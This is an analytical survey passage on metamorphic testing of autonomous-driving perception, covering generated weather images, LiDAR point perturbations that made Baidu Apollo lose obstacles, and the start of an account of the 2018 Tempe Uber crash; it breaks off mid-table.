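The obvious training material would be pairs of photographs that show the same stretch of road from the same spot, once in sunshine and once in snow. Hardly anyone has such pairs. DeepRoad uses an existing method called UNIT, which needs only one collection of sunny images and one of snowy images, taken anywhere. For each kind of weather, UNIT has an encoder, which condenses an image into a list of numbers, and a generator, which turns such a list back into an image. Both encoders use the same code, so a left-hand bend should produce the same numbers in any weather. To turn a sunny image x into a snowy one, the program encodes it as a sunny image and decodes it as a snowy one:

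τ(x) = G_snow(E_sun(x)).

Training pushes the networks towards several goals at once. Each encoder and generator must together reproduce images of their own kind of weather. A further network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated snow from real snow while the generator learns to fool it, and this contest makes UNIT a generative adversarial network, or GAN. An image that goes from sun to snow and back must also come out roughly as it went in:

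G_sun(E_snow(G_snow(E_sun(x)))) ≈ x.

The round trip makes the generator less likely to drop a bend or a car, because it would have to restore the missing feature on the way back. Omissions are still possible, since no part of the training checks for particular objects.

The sunny images came from two Udacity motorway recordings with 20,826 frames in total. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames from about half an hour of YouTube footage of heavy snow, and another 1,000 from a little over an hour of hard rain. They removed the frames in which a wiper crossed the windscreen.

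The metamorphic relation is that a network N should steer the same way in both versions, and DeepRoad reports a violation if

|N(x) − N(τ(x))| > ε,

with ε set to 10, 20, 30 or 40 degrees. Unlike DeepTest, DeepRoad compares the network's two outputs directly, so it needs no labels. On the other hand, a network that is equally wrong in sunshine and in snow passes.

The table gives the number of violations for three networks from the Udacity project.

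| Weather | Network | ε = 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Rwightman was the steadiest network, although it had ranked below the other two in Udacity's contest, so accuracy on ordinary recordings was a poor guide to stability here. Autumn's count in rain is the same at every tolerance, so its steering angle changed either by less than 10 degrees or by more than 40. That looks more like a failure on one group of images than a gradual decline in performance.

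Zhang and colleagues suspected that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. Another possible cause is the way DeepRoad generates its images. It repaints every frame separately, so its snow and smears may jump between frames in a way that real weather doesn't. Autumn steers by optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame, so it would register these jumps as motion. In that case, many of Autumn's violations would be due more to the generator than to difficulty driving in snow.

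### A check for unfamiliar images

The conference version of *DeepRoad*, which Zhang and colleagues presented in September 2018, adds a check meant to run in the car. The check compares each camera image with the training images and rejects it if it differs too much from them, so that a human driver can take over. Because comparing raw pixels did not separate the kinds of weather, the check passes each image through VGGNet, a network trained to recognise objects, and records which visual features it detects and which occur together. The check reduces this record to three numbers and averages the image's distances to the 100 nearest of 600 training images. With the limit on this average set at 2.5, the check rejected all of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones.

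Rejecting one sunny frame in five is a lot for a system that is supposed to summon a driver. The check may have responded to differences in camera and road as well as weather, because the rainy and snowy images came from YouTube, while the sunny ones came from the same Udacity collection as the training images. Zhang and colleagues used only real images in this experiment. Running the check on DeepRoad's generated snow images would have shown whether they resemble real ones in the way that matters to a network.

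### When the changed answer is the right one

A violation indicates a fault in the steering network only if the generated image still shows the same road and objects as the original, and the law still requires the same driving. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that a GAN may remove trees or cars, and that they had no good measure of image quality. They printed examples and left readers to judge them.

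Suppose a painted line on a slow street leads the car to the left around a hatched area, with no kerb or post to mark it. On the sunny image, the network steers 12 degrees to the left. The generator then covers the road with smooth snow, which hides the line and the hatching. The new image shows a straight, empty street, and the network steers straight ahead. The two angles differ by 12 degrees, so DeepRoad reports a violation if the tolerance is 10 degrees. But anybody who saw only the second image would also drive straight on, so the report is a false alarm. A network that still steered 12 degrees to the left would pass, although the second image shows no reason to turn.

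Real snow also hides lane markings, so the generated image might be realistic. A car with a detailed map could still locate the line. In that case, the test has usefully shown that a camera alone isn't enough on this street, but retraining the steering network won't fix the problem.

Rain also lowers the general speed limit on French motorways from 130 to 110 km/h, so a relation that required the same speed in rain would fail a car for obeying the limit.

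### DILLEMA, and why invalid images gather among the failures

A GAN of this kind has to be trained on a separate collection of images for each new kind of weather. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using ready-made models. One model describes the original image in words. A language model picks out what could change without changing the right answer, and rewrites the description, for example with snow in place of cloud. A diffusion model then produces the new image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until a picture that fits the description remains. DILLEMA also gives the diffusion model the outlines from the original image so that objects stay in place.

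Baresi and colleagues made 125,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and 10,000 from SHIFT, a set of simulated driving scenes. They paid online workers to judge samples of these images, five workers to an image, and discarded any question on which fewer than four agreed. The workers correctly classified 99.7% of 300 altered ImageNet photographs chosen at random. They judged only 82.7% to be valid in a sample of 100 that the image classifier ResNet18 had misclassified.

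Invalid images are likely to make up a larger share of the failures than of the test set. If the generator turns a dog into a cat but the label stays "dog", a network that correctly answers "cat" is recorded as failing. If 10 of 1,000 images are invalid, and a network fails on all 10 and on 50 of the 990 valid ones, invalid images make up 1% of the test set but 17% of the failures. For a better network that fails on only 10 of the valid images, they make up half of the failures, so a tester has more reason to check the image before trusting a reported failure.

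This effect is too weak to explain DILLEMA's figures. ResNet18 failed on 53% of the generated images, so even if every invalid image was among the failures, the invalid share of failures could only be roughly double the overall share, 0.6% instead of 0.3%. The study found 17.3%. At that rate, a random 300 images, which should have included about 160 failures, would have contained about 28 invalid images among those failures, yet people found one. Either the workers applied a stricter standard to the second sample or those 100 images weren't typical. Baresi and colleagues used the lower validity figure to correct their results, which reduces the average failure rate of three classifiers from 47.0% to 38.9%, compared with 3.1% on the original test images.

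Generators that search for failures can also change an image so that its original label no longer applies. A program that keeps altering a picture of a digit until the network changes its answer may turn it into a different digit, which the network has then read correctly. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, ran five generators and asked 220 people to judge the resulting images, all of which a network had apparently misclassified. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the task's list, and ask separately whether that label is still the original one. In one task, every test began with a house number showing a 5. People judged 90% of the images from a tool called Sinvad valid, but only 9% of those were still a 5. Across the five tools, an average of 38% of the valid house-number images kept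 their label.

Automatic checks don't yet replace people here. Riccio and Tonella tried two that, like DeepRoad's, measure how unfamiliar an image is, and these agreed with people 78% of the time. The checks accepted everything that the tools made for the ImageNet task, including Sinvad's images, although people rejected four of the ten on which the human assessors agreed. The checks also rejected nearly all of another tool's black-and-white house numbers, while people could read 61% of them. Such errors can occur because an unfamiliar image may still be clear, while one full of familiar textures may show nothing recognizable. Human checking is laborious, though. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), a comparison of 15 test generators, involved 364 assessors.

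DILLEMA's human study provides much less evidence for driving. In a sample of 100 altered SHIFT scenes, people confirmed that 98.9% still showed the road and that all the vehicles were still there, but only 84.6% of the scenes with pedestrians (11 of 13) had kept them. With so few scenes, the true rate of loss could be anywhere from about 2% to 45%. The tested network, which assigns a type to every pixel, had an error rate on pedestrians 34 percentage points higher in the altered scenes than in the originals. Some of those pedestrians may no longer have been in the picture. The label still marks a person there, so a network that correctly reports an empty pavement is marked wrong, and retraining on such images would teach it to detect people who aren't there.

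### TigAug: edits that must change the answer

The relations in DeepRoad and DILLEMA require the output to stay the same. Traffic lights allow a stricter test. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, alter labelled street photographs in twelve ways. Seven imitate weather or camera faults, such as snow, overexposure and motion blur, and a detector m should then report the same lights in the same places:

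m(τ(x)) = m(x).

The other five recolour, move, add, rotate or shrink the lights themselves, and the report should change in the same way as the picture:

m(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)).

To turn a red light green, TigAug cuts it out, shifts its hue, turns it upside down so that the lamps keep their proper order, and blends it back in. It switches all the red and green lights in the picture together, so lights that matched before still match. A detector that reports "red" for every light could pass the snow test on a red light, but it would fail once the light was changed to green.

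Lu and colleagues tested four detectors on two collections of photographs and scored each detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed lights and incorrect detections, measured against the labels. The altered images lowered the score by 39.8% on average. Rotating the lights lowered it the most (63.9%) and shrinking them the least (17.1%).

Graduate students then looked through the altered images from the larger collection, which took two person-months, and judged 27.9% of them unnatural. The share was below 10% for rain and blur but between 32% and 56% for seven of the twelve edits. Lu and colleagues concluded that testers can skip this cleaning, because detectors retrained with or without the unnatural images did about equally well on real photographs. That is a reasonable argument about retraining. For testing it is weaker, because the original detectors'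 scores dropped less once the unnatural images were gone, so the bad images had exaggerated the detectors' weakness. (An unnatural image need not be invalid, since a badly blended red light is still red.)

The colour relation also holds only for detection. A driving model given the edited photograph might still have to wait at the new green light, because a pedestrian could be on the crossing. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) propose, but did not test, a relation with a similar problem, which swaps a stop sign for a red light and treats the two as equivalent. Both require the car to stop, but at a stop sign it may continue as soon as the way is clear.

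### Looking real and giving the right verdict

DeepRoad counted violations but didn't show that they were related to crashes. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique looked for that connection in a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the car and its surroundings. They took recordings of a simulated car that included 196 crashes, and used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL to repaint the camera images with a different background, with snow or with a narrower lane. A violation of the relation counted as a crash warning. The snow version warned of 141 crashes, and DeepRoad warned of 44. The snow version's warnings were right 66.2% of the time, compared with 15.0% for DeepRoad's.

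The comparison of warnings is unbalanced because the snow version had only 480 uneventful cases and DeepRoad had 3,901. The snow version raised false alarms in 15% of its uneventful cases and DeepRoad in 6.4%. At the same 15% rate over 3,901 cases, the snow version would have raised about 585 false alarms, and only 19% of its warnings would have been right. A car that stopped at every warning would then usually stop for nothing, although the snow version still caught far more crashes than DeepRoad did.

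Whether people find generated images convincing is easier to measure, and the results are good. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), a study of lane detection, had 100 people rate 150 simulated and 150 real images for naturalness. The simulated images averaged 3.89 and the real ones 3.98. Networks can be more sensitive than people to the remaining differences. When the researchers trained a lane detector on one kind of image and tested it on the other, there was still a performance gap. They considered it acceptable and were able to narrow it by adding a few real images to the training data.

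Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *CoLT-Drive*, also checked whether test results on generated images carry over to real ones. They inserted unusual objects, such as shopping carts and fallen trees, into 29 driving scenes to make 3,536 test images. People rated the realism of a sample at 4.31, against 4.58 for real images. The tested models ranked similarly on generated and real images, with a correlation of 0.93. This supports using such images to decide which of two models is better, but it doesn't show that a particular failure would also happen on a real road, because the rankings could agree even if every model did worse on generated images.

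In Tang and colleagues' study, three reviewers looked at the generated images and listed every acceptable action, such as slowing down and keeping to the lane, instead of assuming how the right answer would change. This removes the false alarms that come from inherited labels, but it gives up the main advantage of metamorphic testing, which is that people don't have to label the new images. The reviewers independently produced identical lists for only 78.5% of the images they labelled from scratch.

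*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, describes two ways artificial tests mislead. A simulation that is easier than real driving hides failures and creates false confidence, while one with artefacts produces false alarms. Of the studies reviewed, 94% measured the gap between simulation and reality or validated an attempt to reduce it. But only 61 studies combined different kinds of measure, such as how closely the images resemble real ones and how the car behaves, and even these don't establish which difference changed a test's verdict. For example, a generated road marking that looks slightly wrong may have no effect on the car, or it may be the sole cause of the failure.

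### Human perception as the standard

A tester who alters an image needs to know how far the change can go before a different answer becomes reasonable. Hu and colleagues proposed that a system should tolerate any change that leaves a person's judgement unchanged. They first estimated this limit with a mathematical model of vision. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) instead measured it by asking about 2,000 participants to recognise cars in images altered in eight ways, including frost, blur, brightness and noise.

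They express the size of a change as

Δ = 1 − VIF,

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. Changes that people can't see, or that improve the image, count as Δ = 0. For frost, the experiments gave a limit of Δ = 0.84 for accuracy, so a network's accuracy on frosted images up to that limit must be no lower than on the originals. A separate requirement covers consistency and applies up to Δ = 0.91: the network should give the same answer with and without the frost, whether or not that answer is correct. Only the accuracy requirement needs labels.

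The proposal replaces an arbitrary setting, like DeepTest's rotations of up to 30 degrees, with one that a tester can justify. It also covers large, visible changes, whereas much earlier work on robustness was limited to changes that people can hardly notice. In tests on 13 image classifiers, it exposed weaknesses that existing methods had missed.

It is less useful for generated scenes, because the formula suits changes such as blur, noise and lower contrast, which degrade a picture without rearranging it. If a generator erases a lane marking or a distant pedestrian, only a few pixels change and Δ may stay close to zero, even though the car should now drive differently. The experiments also concerned recognising a car, and someone who can still recognise one through frost may badly misjudge its distance.

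People also make mistakes, and they disagree. In Riccio and Tonella's study, pairs of assessors agreed on whether an image was a valid house number in only 68% to 76% of cases, depending on the tool. On a dark road, a person may overlook a pedestrian in black clothing both before and after the tester alters the image. A network that also misses the pedestrian both times then satisfies the consistency requirement, because the person's judgement hasn't changed. Human performance is therefore best treated as a minimum, as Hu and colleagues present it, and a car with sensors that work in the dark should do better.

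The standard is hard to apply to LiDAR because people have no everyday skill in reading point clouds. If a tester deletes ten points from a frame of 100,000, someone viewing the frame will probably notice nothing, but those points may be the only ones that came from a distant pedestrian. To decide which changes a LiDAR system should tolerate, a tester has to use the geometry of the scene, for instance by checking whether the altered points lie anywhere the car could drive.

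## Baidu Apollo: random LiDAR points that made obstacles disappear

Apollo is open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, which also uses it in its own self-driving vehicles. Zhou and Sun (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, tested the part that finds obstacles in LiDAR point clouds. They added a few random points away from the road to recorded frames and checked whether Apollo still found the obstacles on the road. In some frames it found fewer, even with only ten added points.

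### How Apollo turns points into obstacles

Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, an undated guide, describes the steps, starting with a map filter. A detailed map marks the region of interest, which covers the road surface and junctions. The filter divides the surroundings into cells 25 centimetres wide and checks whether each laser point falls in a cell inside the region. Points from buildings and roadside trees fall outside.

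A neural network then detects obstacles using an overhead grid that extends 60 metres from the sensor in each direction. The grid has 512 × 512 cells, each about 23 centimetres wide. For each cell, the software calculates eight numbers, such as the number of points, the height of the highest point, and whether the cell is empty. The network uses these numbers to estimate whether the cell belongs to an obstacle and, if so, the obstacle's centre, height and type. The software groups cells with the same estimated obstacle centre into a candidate obstacle. It discards candidates with an average confidence below 0.1 or fewer than three laser points.

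Finally, a box builder draws the smallest rectangle that fits around each obstacle. Apollo also tracks obstacles from frame to frame, smooths their classifications over time and combines the results with radar data. Zhou and Sun tested only the map filter, the network and the box builder.

### Adding points away from the road

Let A be a LiDAR frame and A′ a copy with a small number of extra points outside the region of interest. Let O and O′ be the sets of obstacles that Apollo finds inside the region in A and A′. The metamorphic relation is

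O ⊆ O′.

Every obstacle detected in the original frame must also be detected in the altered one. As Zhou and Sun put it, a small insect 100 metres away, outside the region, should not interfere with the detection of a pedestrian in front of the car. This relation has a firmer basis than DeepTest's assumption that fog leaves the steering angle unchanged, because it follows from Baidu's description of the map filter. If the filter removes all points outside the region, adding more points there can't affect detection.

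The source tests came from a recording that Baidu's engineers made on the morning of 6 September 2017 with a Velodyne HDL-64E laser scanner. Zhou and Sun drew 1,000 frames at random and ran Apollo on each one before and after scattering n extra points outside the region. They gave each new point a random brightness and a random height between the lowest and highest points in the frame. They did this for n = 10, 100 and 1,000, for 6,000 runs in total. The original frames usually had more than 100,000 points.

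| Added points | Share of a 100,000-point frame | Frames with fewer obstacles (of 1,000) | Violation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 27 | 2.7% | 1.9–3.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 121 | 12.1% | 10.2–14.3% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 335 | 33.5% | 30.6–36.5% |

In one example, a pedestrian disappeared after Zhou and Sun added ten points. In another, three cars disappeared after they added 1,000.

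The confidence intervals (calculated here with Wilson's method) are too narrow because they treat the frames as independent. A scanner that measures a million points per second and puts 100,000 in a frame produces about ten frames per second, so neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. The recording also covers only one morning's driving, so the rates may not apply to other roads.

Zhou and Sun wrote that ten points could make the car miss an obstacle "with 2.7% probability". That figure is the share of frames in which the number of obstacles fell, not the chance that a particular pedestrian disappears. Their rates by type are also shares of frames. They found violations for cars, pedestrians, cyclists and objects of unknown type. The rate was highest for cars, but this doesn't show that Apollo was worse at detecting them, because a frame with twenty cars and one pedestrian has twenty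 cars that could disappear and only one pedestrian.

The rates also rise more slowly than they would if each added point had a small, independent chance of removing an obstacle. Under that assumption, a rate of 2.7% for ten points would imply about 24% for 100 points and 94% for 1,000. Perhaps only some frames contain an obstacle that Apollo barely detects, and those are the ones that fail. The check may also have missed more losses as the number of points grew.

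### Counting obstacles instead of matching them

For simplicity, Zhou and Sun did not check whether O was a subset of O′. They compared the number of obstacles and recorded a violation whenever |O| > |O′|. If O′ contains everything in O, it can't be the smaller set, so a fall in the number does prove that O ⊆ O′ is false. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose Apollo finds a car and a pedestrian in the original frame:

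O = {car, pedestrian}, O′ = {car, phantom object}.

The pedestrian has disappeared, but the added points have produced a phantom object elsewhere on the road. Both sets contain two objects, so the check misses the loss. It would also miss the loss if one lorry were split into two boxes. Phantoms become more likely as a tester adds more points, so the true number of frames with a lost obstacle may be well above 335 at n = 1,000.

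The check can also report a loss when Apollo hasn't missed anyone. If two pedestrians are walking side by side and Apollo draws one box around both in the altered frame, the count falls from two to one, but the car would still brake for the box. Merging the pedestrians is an error that could matter if they walked off in different directions, but it is much less serious than missing one of them. The total of 335 doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

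Checking the relation literally would not work either, because a box that moves by a millimetre is no longer the same member of the set. The tester has to decide when two boxes represent the same obstacle. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A practical version of the relation would pair each box in O with its own box in O′ and require every pair to have an IoU of at least some threshold.

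The words "its own" are necessary. Suppose the two pedestrians' boxes are each 0.6 metres square, seen from above, with a gap of 0.2 metres between them. The merged box measures 0.6 by 1.4 metres, so its IoU with each original box is 0.36/0.84, or about 0.43. At a threshold of 0.25, both original boxes could match the merged box, and the test would pass. If the merged box can match only one of them, the test reports one pedestrian as lost. At a threshold of 0.5, neither matches, so the test reports both as lost. A tester who wants to know whether the car would still avoid the pedestrians could instead check whether the new boxes cover the space that the old ones did.

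### Would Apollo give the same answer twice?

Some detectors give different results when they process the same frame again. A tester can measure this by running the unchanged frames twice and counting how often the second run finds fewer obstacles. Zhou and Sun ran each original and altered frame once, so their 6,000 runs included no such control. If repeating an unchanged frame had produced fewer obstacles 2% of the time, the ten added points would account for only a small part of the 2.7%. The effect of 1,000 points is much better established, because random variation doesn't depend on how many points the tester adds and so can't explain the rise to 33.5%.

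Later work on Apollo gives some reason to worry about the lowest figure. In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) built a tool called SORBET that alters point clouds by amounts taken mostly from LiDAR sensor specifications. They tested five detectors, including the one in Apollo 5.5, on 3,769 frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. They ran each test five times because some detectors gave different results on identical input. PointPillar's results were the same every time, while the number of obstacles that PointRCNN found in the whole collection varied by four to seven. They also marked Apollo's results as medians of five runs on identical input.

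SORBET's smallest alteration removes at most two points. It had no effect on three of the detectors and changed 17 of PointRCNN's detections, or 0.1%. For Apollo, it changed 245 of 9,777 detections, or 2.5%. Pham and colleagues attribute this to how Apollo discards candidates. If an obstacle's combined confidence is barely above the threshold, losing one point can push that confidence below it. Apollo's minimum of three points per obstacle could have the same effect, since an obstacle with exactly three points disappears when it loses one.

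The rest of Apollo's results suggest that some of the apparent effect of removing two points may be ordinary variation between runs. Removing two points moved 12.5% of its obstacles by more than 10 centimetres, while shifting all of the 100,000 or more points in a frame by up to 2 centimetres moved only about 16%. If two runs on the same unchanged frame already differ for many obstacles, every comparison will include those differences, and taking the median of five comparisons won't remove them. Comparing pairs of runs on the same unchanged frame would show how much of the effect is due to this variation.

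### How points beside the road can matter

Apollo's guide lists a setting called "use_full_cloud", which is on by default. With it on, the software calculates the eight numbers for each cell from all the points in the frame, including those outside the region, even though the description of the map filter implies that those points never reach the network. This would explain Zhou and Sun's result, but the guide is undated, so the setting may not have been on in the version they tested.

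With the setting on, a stray point above the pavement turns an empty cell into an occupied one and gives it a height. The convolutional network combines information from neighbouring cells, so this can change its estimates for cells on the road. The software treats a cell as part of an obstacle only if the network's score is at least 0.5, so a small drop can make it miss a pedestrian whose cells scored barely above that.

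The size of the grid also limits which points can have an effect. The insect 100 metres away would usually be outside it. If Zhou and Sun scattered their points evenly out to the sensor's range of 120 metres, only about a third of them landed on the grid. In that case, about three of the ten points caused the violations in the first row of the table.

Zhou and Sun reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Eight days later, an Uber test car running software they had not tested killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Baidu's perception team replied on 19 March that "it might happen" and suggested fine-tuning the network with data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of existing recordings to the training data. Zhou and Sun pointed out that their failing frames could serve as such copies.

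Retraining would probably make violations less common, but SORBET's results suggest that the improvement may be small. In the final version of the SORBET study, *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2025), Pham, Yang and Yang retrained three of the other detectors, replacing two thirds of the training frames with altered ones. When they shifted all the points by up to 2 centimetres, the number of changed detections was 0.8% to 10.6% lower than before retraining. These must be relative reductions, because the detector that improved most had changed only 6.4% of its detections to begin with. Detectors retrained for a larger alteration, which removed 60% of each obstacle's points, found 4.4% to 5.1% fewer obstacles in the unaltered frames.

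If the cause is the setting, Baidu could also discard the outside points before calculating the numbers for each cell. The network would then receive the same input for A and A′, so O ⊆ O′ would hold however many points the tester added, apart from variation between runs. But the network would lose information about the surroundings, such as a kerb or a wall, that may help it recognise what is on the road. A network trained with that information would need retraining without it.

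### Do random points resemble dust?

Zhou and Sun suggested that the added points could represent small particles in the air or sensor noise, but the points are a crude model of either. A LiDAR sensor sends its laser beams in particular directions, and a randomly placed point usually lies on none of them. Some points may even be outside the sensor's field of view. The HDL-64E covers a vertical angle of only 26.8 degrees, which has to include the road. A point five metres away and three metres above the sensor is 31 degrees above the horizontal, so it is outside that range.

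Real particles also hide things. If a beam hits a water droplet, less light reaches whatever is behind it, and the more distant point may be missing from the frame. Zhou and Sun added points without removing any. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, use a model of fog, rain and snow that does both. It keeps a point at distance d with probability

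P(d) = e^(−αd),

where α sets how bad the weather is, and adds false points close to the sensor, where particles reflect the most light. With α = 0.01 per metre, for example, 74% of the points at 30 metres survive and 55% of those at 60 metres. This is still a simplification, made for speed. Simulating snow from the physics of light scattering took about 35 seconds per frame, and their test car needed each frame within 0.2 seconds.

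A tester could also use recordings of real particles. Zheng, Liu and colleagues scanned water mist and smoke with LiDAR and published the point clouds as the ROLiD dataset. Mist and smoke form clouds, whereas Zhou and Sun spread their points over the whole area around the car. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a dense cloud beside the road would affect the network more or less than the same number of scattered points.

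Realism matters less for this relation than it did for DeepRoad's snow because, as Baidu described the filter, points outside the region should not change the result, whether or not a sensor could produce them. The violations show that Apollo did not work as described. But a tester would need realistic dust to estimate how often it makes obstacles disappear on a real road.

More realistic alterations often make the relation less reliable. If rain removes most of the laser points from a distant cyclist, even a perfect detector may miss the cyclist, so a tester can no longer expect O ⊆ O′ to hold. SORBET's largest alteration has the same problem. It removed 60% of each obstacle's points, roughly the difference between a white car and a black one, and Apollo lost about 20% of its detections. This is a cause for concern because there are black cars on real roads, but some of the missed obstacles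 may have had too few points left for any detector to find them.

### What happens when an obstacle disappears for one frame

At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, a car travels 1.4 metres between frames. If a pedestrian disappears from one frame and reappears in the next, the car may drive no differently. Zhou and Sun's experiment left out Apollo's tracking and fusion stages, which exist partly to bridge such gaps. The tracker predicts each obstacle's next position by assuming constant velocity, and the fusion stage keeps an obstacle as long as a result from at least one sensor is still valid.

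If Apollo lost an obstacle in 2.7% of frames, and each loss were independent of the others, it would lose the obstacle in five consecutive frames about once in 70 million attempts. But losses are unlikely to be independent. An obstacle that is barely above the threshold in one frame will probably be close to it in the next, and a cloud of dust lasts for many frames. Zhou and Sun chose their frames at random, so their results don't show whether losses tend to occur in consecutive frames. The tracker also can't predict the position of an obstacle that Apollo has never detected, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, so every missed frame delays the car's reaction.

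Pham and colleagues tested how one missing frame affects Trajectron++, a program that predicts the paths of other road users. They replaced an obstacle's position in one frame with its position in the previous frame. The predicted path moved sideways by 1.8 metres on average, and in the worst 1% of cases its end point moved by 9.8 metres. This probably overstates the effect of losing one LiDAR frame. The recordings came from nuScenes, a dataset that gives obstacles' positions only twice a second, so a car at 36 km/h moves 5 metres between frames. Repeating the old position makes such a car appear to stop for half a second and then jump. A tracker like Apollo's would fill the gap with a position further along the road.

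Pham and colleagues also fed position errors to Apollo's prediction software while Apollo drove alongside another car in a simulator. The results are hard to interpret. A sideways error of 6 centimetres in every frame changed the other car's predicted path by 0.79 metres, while an error of 5.9 metres changed it by only 0.01 metres. Apollo's predictions fluctuated so much between runs that the team repeated each test twenty times and kept only the runs similar enough to compare. Apollo sometimes stopped briefly for no reason, but it did not change its planned path.

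Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco altered the LiDAR data of a real Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself at 20 km/h on a public street with parked vehicles. They had first applied the same alterations to a recording and measured the percentage of original detections that still had a match. This percentage expresses the relation O ⊆ O′ as a score instead of a pass or fail.

The score was a poor predictor of how well the car drove. When Lambertenghi and colleagues removed points at random, as few as 65% of detections survived, but the car completed the route even at the highest severity. With impulse noise, which gives some points large errors, at least 94.7% of detections survived, yet the car failed at all three severities. They think the timing of the losses explains this. During the drives, parked vehicles disappeared and reappeared in consecutive frames, which prevented the planning software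 from settling on a stable path. They suggest that even a brief loss can cause a collision.

The explanation is plausible but tentative. The 119 test drives covered more than 50 kinds of camera and LiDAR alteration at several severities, so there were few repeats and some failures may have been due to chance. Unlike Apollo's, the car's LiDAR software grouped nearby points by a geometric rule and used no neural network, which shows that obstacle detection can be fragile even without machine learning. A tester can look for the same problem in recordings by altering a whole sequence and measuring the longest time each obstacle goes undetected.

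### Other relations and other sensors

A tester can also alter the objects themselves instead of adding stray points. *MetaLiDAR* (2024) presents a tool that does this with three relations for individual objects. The tool found 181,547 inconsistencies in five LiDAR detectors, but that total depends on how many altered frames it produced as well as on how often the detectors failed. For such alterations, the tester has to restrict the subset relation to obstacles that the laser can still reach. If the tester inserts a lorry in front of a cyclist, the lorry blocks the laser, so the cyclist should disappear from the list.

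In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) tested Apollo's camera software by changing the brightness of parts of the picture, and found that it detected obstacles inconsistently. Zhang's doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, *Validating Autonomous Driving* (2025), explains the reasoning behind the metamorphic relations. If changing the brightness of an area around an obstacle makes the detector miss it, extending that area closer to the obstacle makes the picture harder to read, so the detector should still miss it. The relation is violated if the detector finds the obstacle again.

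This relation is unusual because the detector violates it by correctly finding an obstacle that it had wrongly lost. The violation is still useful because it suggests that the loss had little to do with how visible the obstacle was. But a further change doesn't necessarily make detection harder, so the relation is a hypothesis about the detector, not a requirement for safe driving. A subset relation requiring that a moderate change in background brightness not remove an obstacle would be easier to defend.

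A car that combines several sensors may still detect an obstacle that one of them misses. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) presents FADE, a tool that introduces faults into the camera and LiDAR data and checks whether the whole system still drives safely. One of its examples is a LiDAR sensor that a bumpy road has knocked out of position. This kind of test includes the stages that Zhou and Sun left out, but a system can pass despite a weakness. If LiDAR misses a pedestrian and the camera still detects them, the car brakes correctly, although it now depends on the camera alone. A tester can detect this by checking O ⊆ O′ twice, once for the obstacles from LiDAR and once for the combined list.

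Altered point clouds can also slow the software down. *ADPerf Investigating and Testing Performance in Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a tool that changes LiDAR frames so that Apollo's combined perception takes longer to process them. Every obstacle may still be on the list, so O ⊆ O′ holds, but the list arrives late. At 50 km/h, a car travels another 7 metres during a half-second delay before it can react. To catch this, the tester has to record both whether and when each obstacle appears on the list.

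## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian whose classification kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The software was in control, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Herzberg was on the software's list of detected obstacles for the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her. This differs from the failure in Zhou and Sun's tests of Apollo, where obstacles disappeared from the list.

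At first, the car seemed not to have detected Herzberg. The police released a video in which it neither braked nor swerved. She appears in the video only about 2 seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found the visibility considerably better than it looked in the video. Engineers questioned the car's LiDAR. Velodyne, which made the sensor, answered that it could image Herzberg and her bicycle clearly but did not decide when to brake. In May, Fortune (2018) reported preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, that the system had identified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the full sequence.

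### How each change affected her predicted path

Uber's software combined LiDAR, radar and camera data and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that the software assigned based on its type. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to an object of type "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's type changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

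The car was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from the left.

| Seconds before impact | Type | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane |
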